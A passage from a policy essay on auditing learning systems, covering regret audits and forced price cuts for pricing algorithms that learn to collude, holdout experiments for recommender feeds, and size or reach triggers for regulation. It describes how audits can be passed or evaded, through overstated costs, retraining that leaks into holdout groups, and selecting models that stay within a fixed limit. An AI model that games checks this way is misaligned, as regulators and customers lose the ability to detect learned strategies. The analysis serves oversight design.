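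Sellers could also pass by overstating their costs. The audit passes a seller if its regret is low for any cost in the range the auditor considers possible. In Calvano and colleagues' market, production costs 1, but a seller charging the monopoly price would have no regret if its cost were about 1.53. In Hartline and colleagues' simulations, Q-learning sellers failed when the auditor had a narrow, accurate cost range and passed when the range extended far above their real costs. Auditors therefore have to investigate costs in each market.

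High regret doesn't prove that a program has learned a strategy. The programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested charged high prices because they had never learned to undercut properly, and they would probably fail the audit along with programs that punish rivals. Hartline and colleagues accept this because their rule is based on the results of a particular run, not the algorithm's design. That makes sense for protecting customers, who pay the same high price either way, but a failed audit wouldn't show whether a program had gained a strategic capability.

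The forced price cuts that Tran and Yu used can distinguish these cases, but they require copies of both the programs and the market. Exact copies aren't always possible. When the researchers ran two copies without forcing any change, locally hosted language models gave the same answer in 94–98% of calls, while models accessed through OpenAI's service did so in only 23–45%. The mismatch adds noise but no bias, so a regulator could compensate with more trials. It would also need to get the programs from rival companies, which would probably object that the programs are trade secrets.

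### Who should have to run these checks?

Companies have little reason to publish evidence that their systems steer people, so a law would have to specify which companies must look for it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest regulating companies instead of individual models. Their sample law covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on certain AI research and development. A company's size changes more slowly than its models do, and a size trigger avoids having to count compute for models that never stop learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that counting all the compute used to run such a model would make a compute threshold extremely broad.

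However, the proposal explicitly excludes narrow machine-learning systems. Its sample wording counts only spending on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks, which would exclude Meta's spending on GEM. Meta and Google would probably qualify through their language models, so lawmakers could add duties for the companies' feeds. But the trigger would miss small users of pricing software, such as the German petrol stations.

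For feeds, it works better to base the trigger on how many people the system reaches. The DSA already does this, and a Rhode Island bill described in BillTrack50's *H7954* (2026) would cover social media platforms with over a million monthly US users. The ACLU of Rhode Island's *Social Media Algorithms (H 7954)* (2026) opposes the bill because it may violate the First Amendment, and lists the bill as held for further study.

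A law on pricing software could apply once a set share of the competing sellers in a market use it. The total number of users would be a poor threshold, because in the German study, margins in two-station markets rose only when both stations adopted the software. A threshold based on share would cover a small town where both petrol stations use it, but regulators would first need to know which sellers do.

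Compute alone would be a worse trigger, because it would cover GEM and miss the small programs that learned to punish price cuts. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" and warns that it would make frontier rules less targeted. Maldonado cites the research group Epoch AI's projection that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2030. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes frontier rules as a layer on top of sector rules, which lets sector regulators concentrate on what they know best. Both arguments favour having platform and competition regulators check feeds and prices.

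This would also help answer the objection that new duties would draw attention away from more dangerous models. Regulators have few technical experts, as Ball and Ramakrishnan stress, and an expert who spends a month on a video feed can't spend it on a model that might help build a weapon. But the economists who audit petrol prices are probably not the experts a frontier regulator needs.

### Holdouts and limits on change

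For feeds, the most developed proposal is the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025). It would require platforms to continuously run holdout experiments lasting at least 12 months each, publish the aggregate results and have an independent party audit them. The institute says many platforms already maintain holdout groups. It argues that in the EU, these experiments would fit into the risk assessments and audits that the DSA already requires, so they wouldn't need a separate set of rules.

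But the wording of the proposed laws could defeat this purpose. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill* (2025) defines a holdout group as users exempt from "design changes" to the recommender. Bills before the Illinois and Minnesota legislatures use nearly the same definition. A company could argue that weekly retraining changes the recommender's weights, not its design. If it kept retraining the held-out users' model, any strategy learned through retraining could reach both groups, and the comparison would not reveal it. A law meant to detect capability creep would also have to require that the held-out users' model keep the same weights.

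Better Feeds also calls for platforms to publish the data their recommenders use and the weight they give each signal. Companies could object that this would reveal trade secrets and help spammers. Aggregate holdout results would reveal much less and be more useful for detecting learned strategy, which doesn't appear in a list of signals.

Another option is to make companies declare in advance how much retraining may change behaviour, as in the FDA's plans for medical devices. In the worked example, a company might promise that regular users would never be more than two points easier for the frozen model to predict than held-out users. The four-point difference would exceed that limit, so updates would stop until someone investigated. The limit would also catch gradual change because its baseline is fixed.

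But a fixed limit can become a target. Meta's correction for skewed ads met its legal target, which was measured in views, but sometimes reduced how many people saw an ad. If a company repeatedly selected models that stayed within the limit, it might favour ones that changed people in ways the test didn't measure. An auditor could reduce this risk by adding measures the company didn't know about in advance.

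*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) considers similar options for general-purpose models, including continuous monitoring and limits on how developers let their models change. An audit before release becomes less useful if a model later gains new abilities. Wilf-Townsend also worries that continual learning could give inexperienced users control over a model's abilities, and that monitoring each user's version could invade that user's privacy.

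Feeds are easier to oversee because the company runs the model and decides when to retrain it, so responsibility is clearer than if every user had a separate version. Regulators could also monitor averages across large groups without seeing any individual's history. Timing is a harder problem, because a company can't assemble a holdout group for a year that has already passed. If it hasn't kept the old model either, even a regulator with full access would have nothing to compare the new one with.
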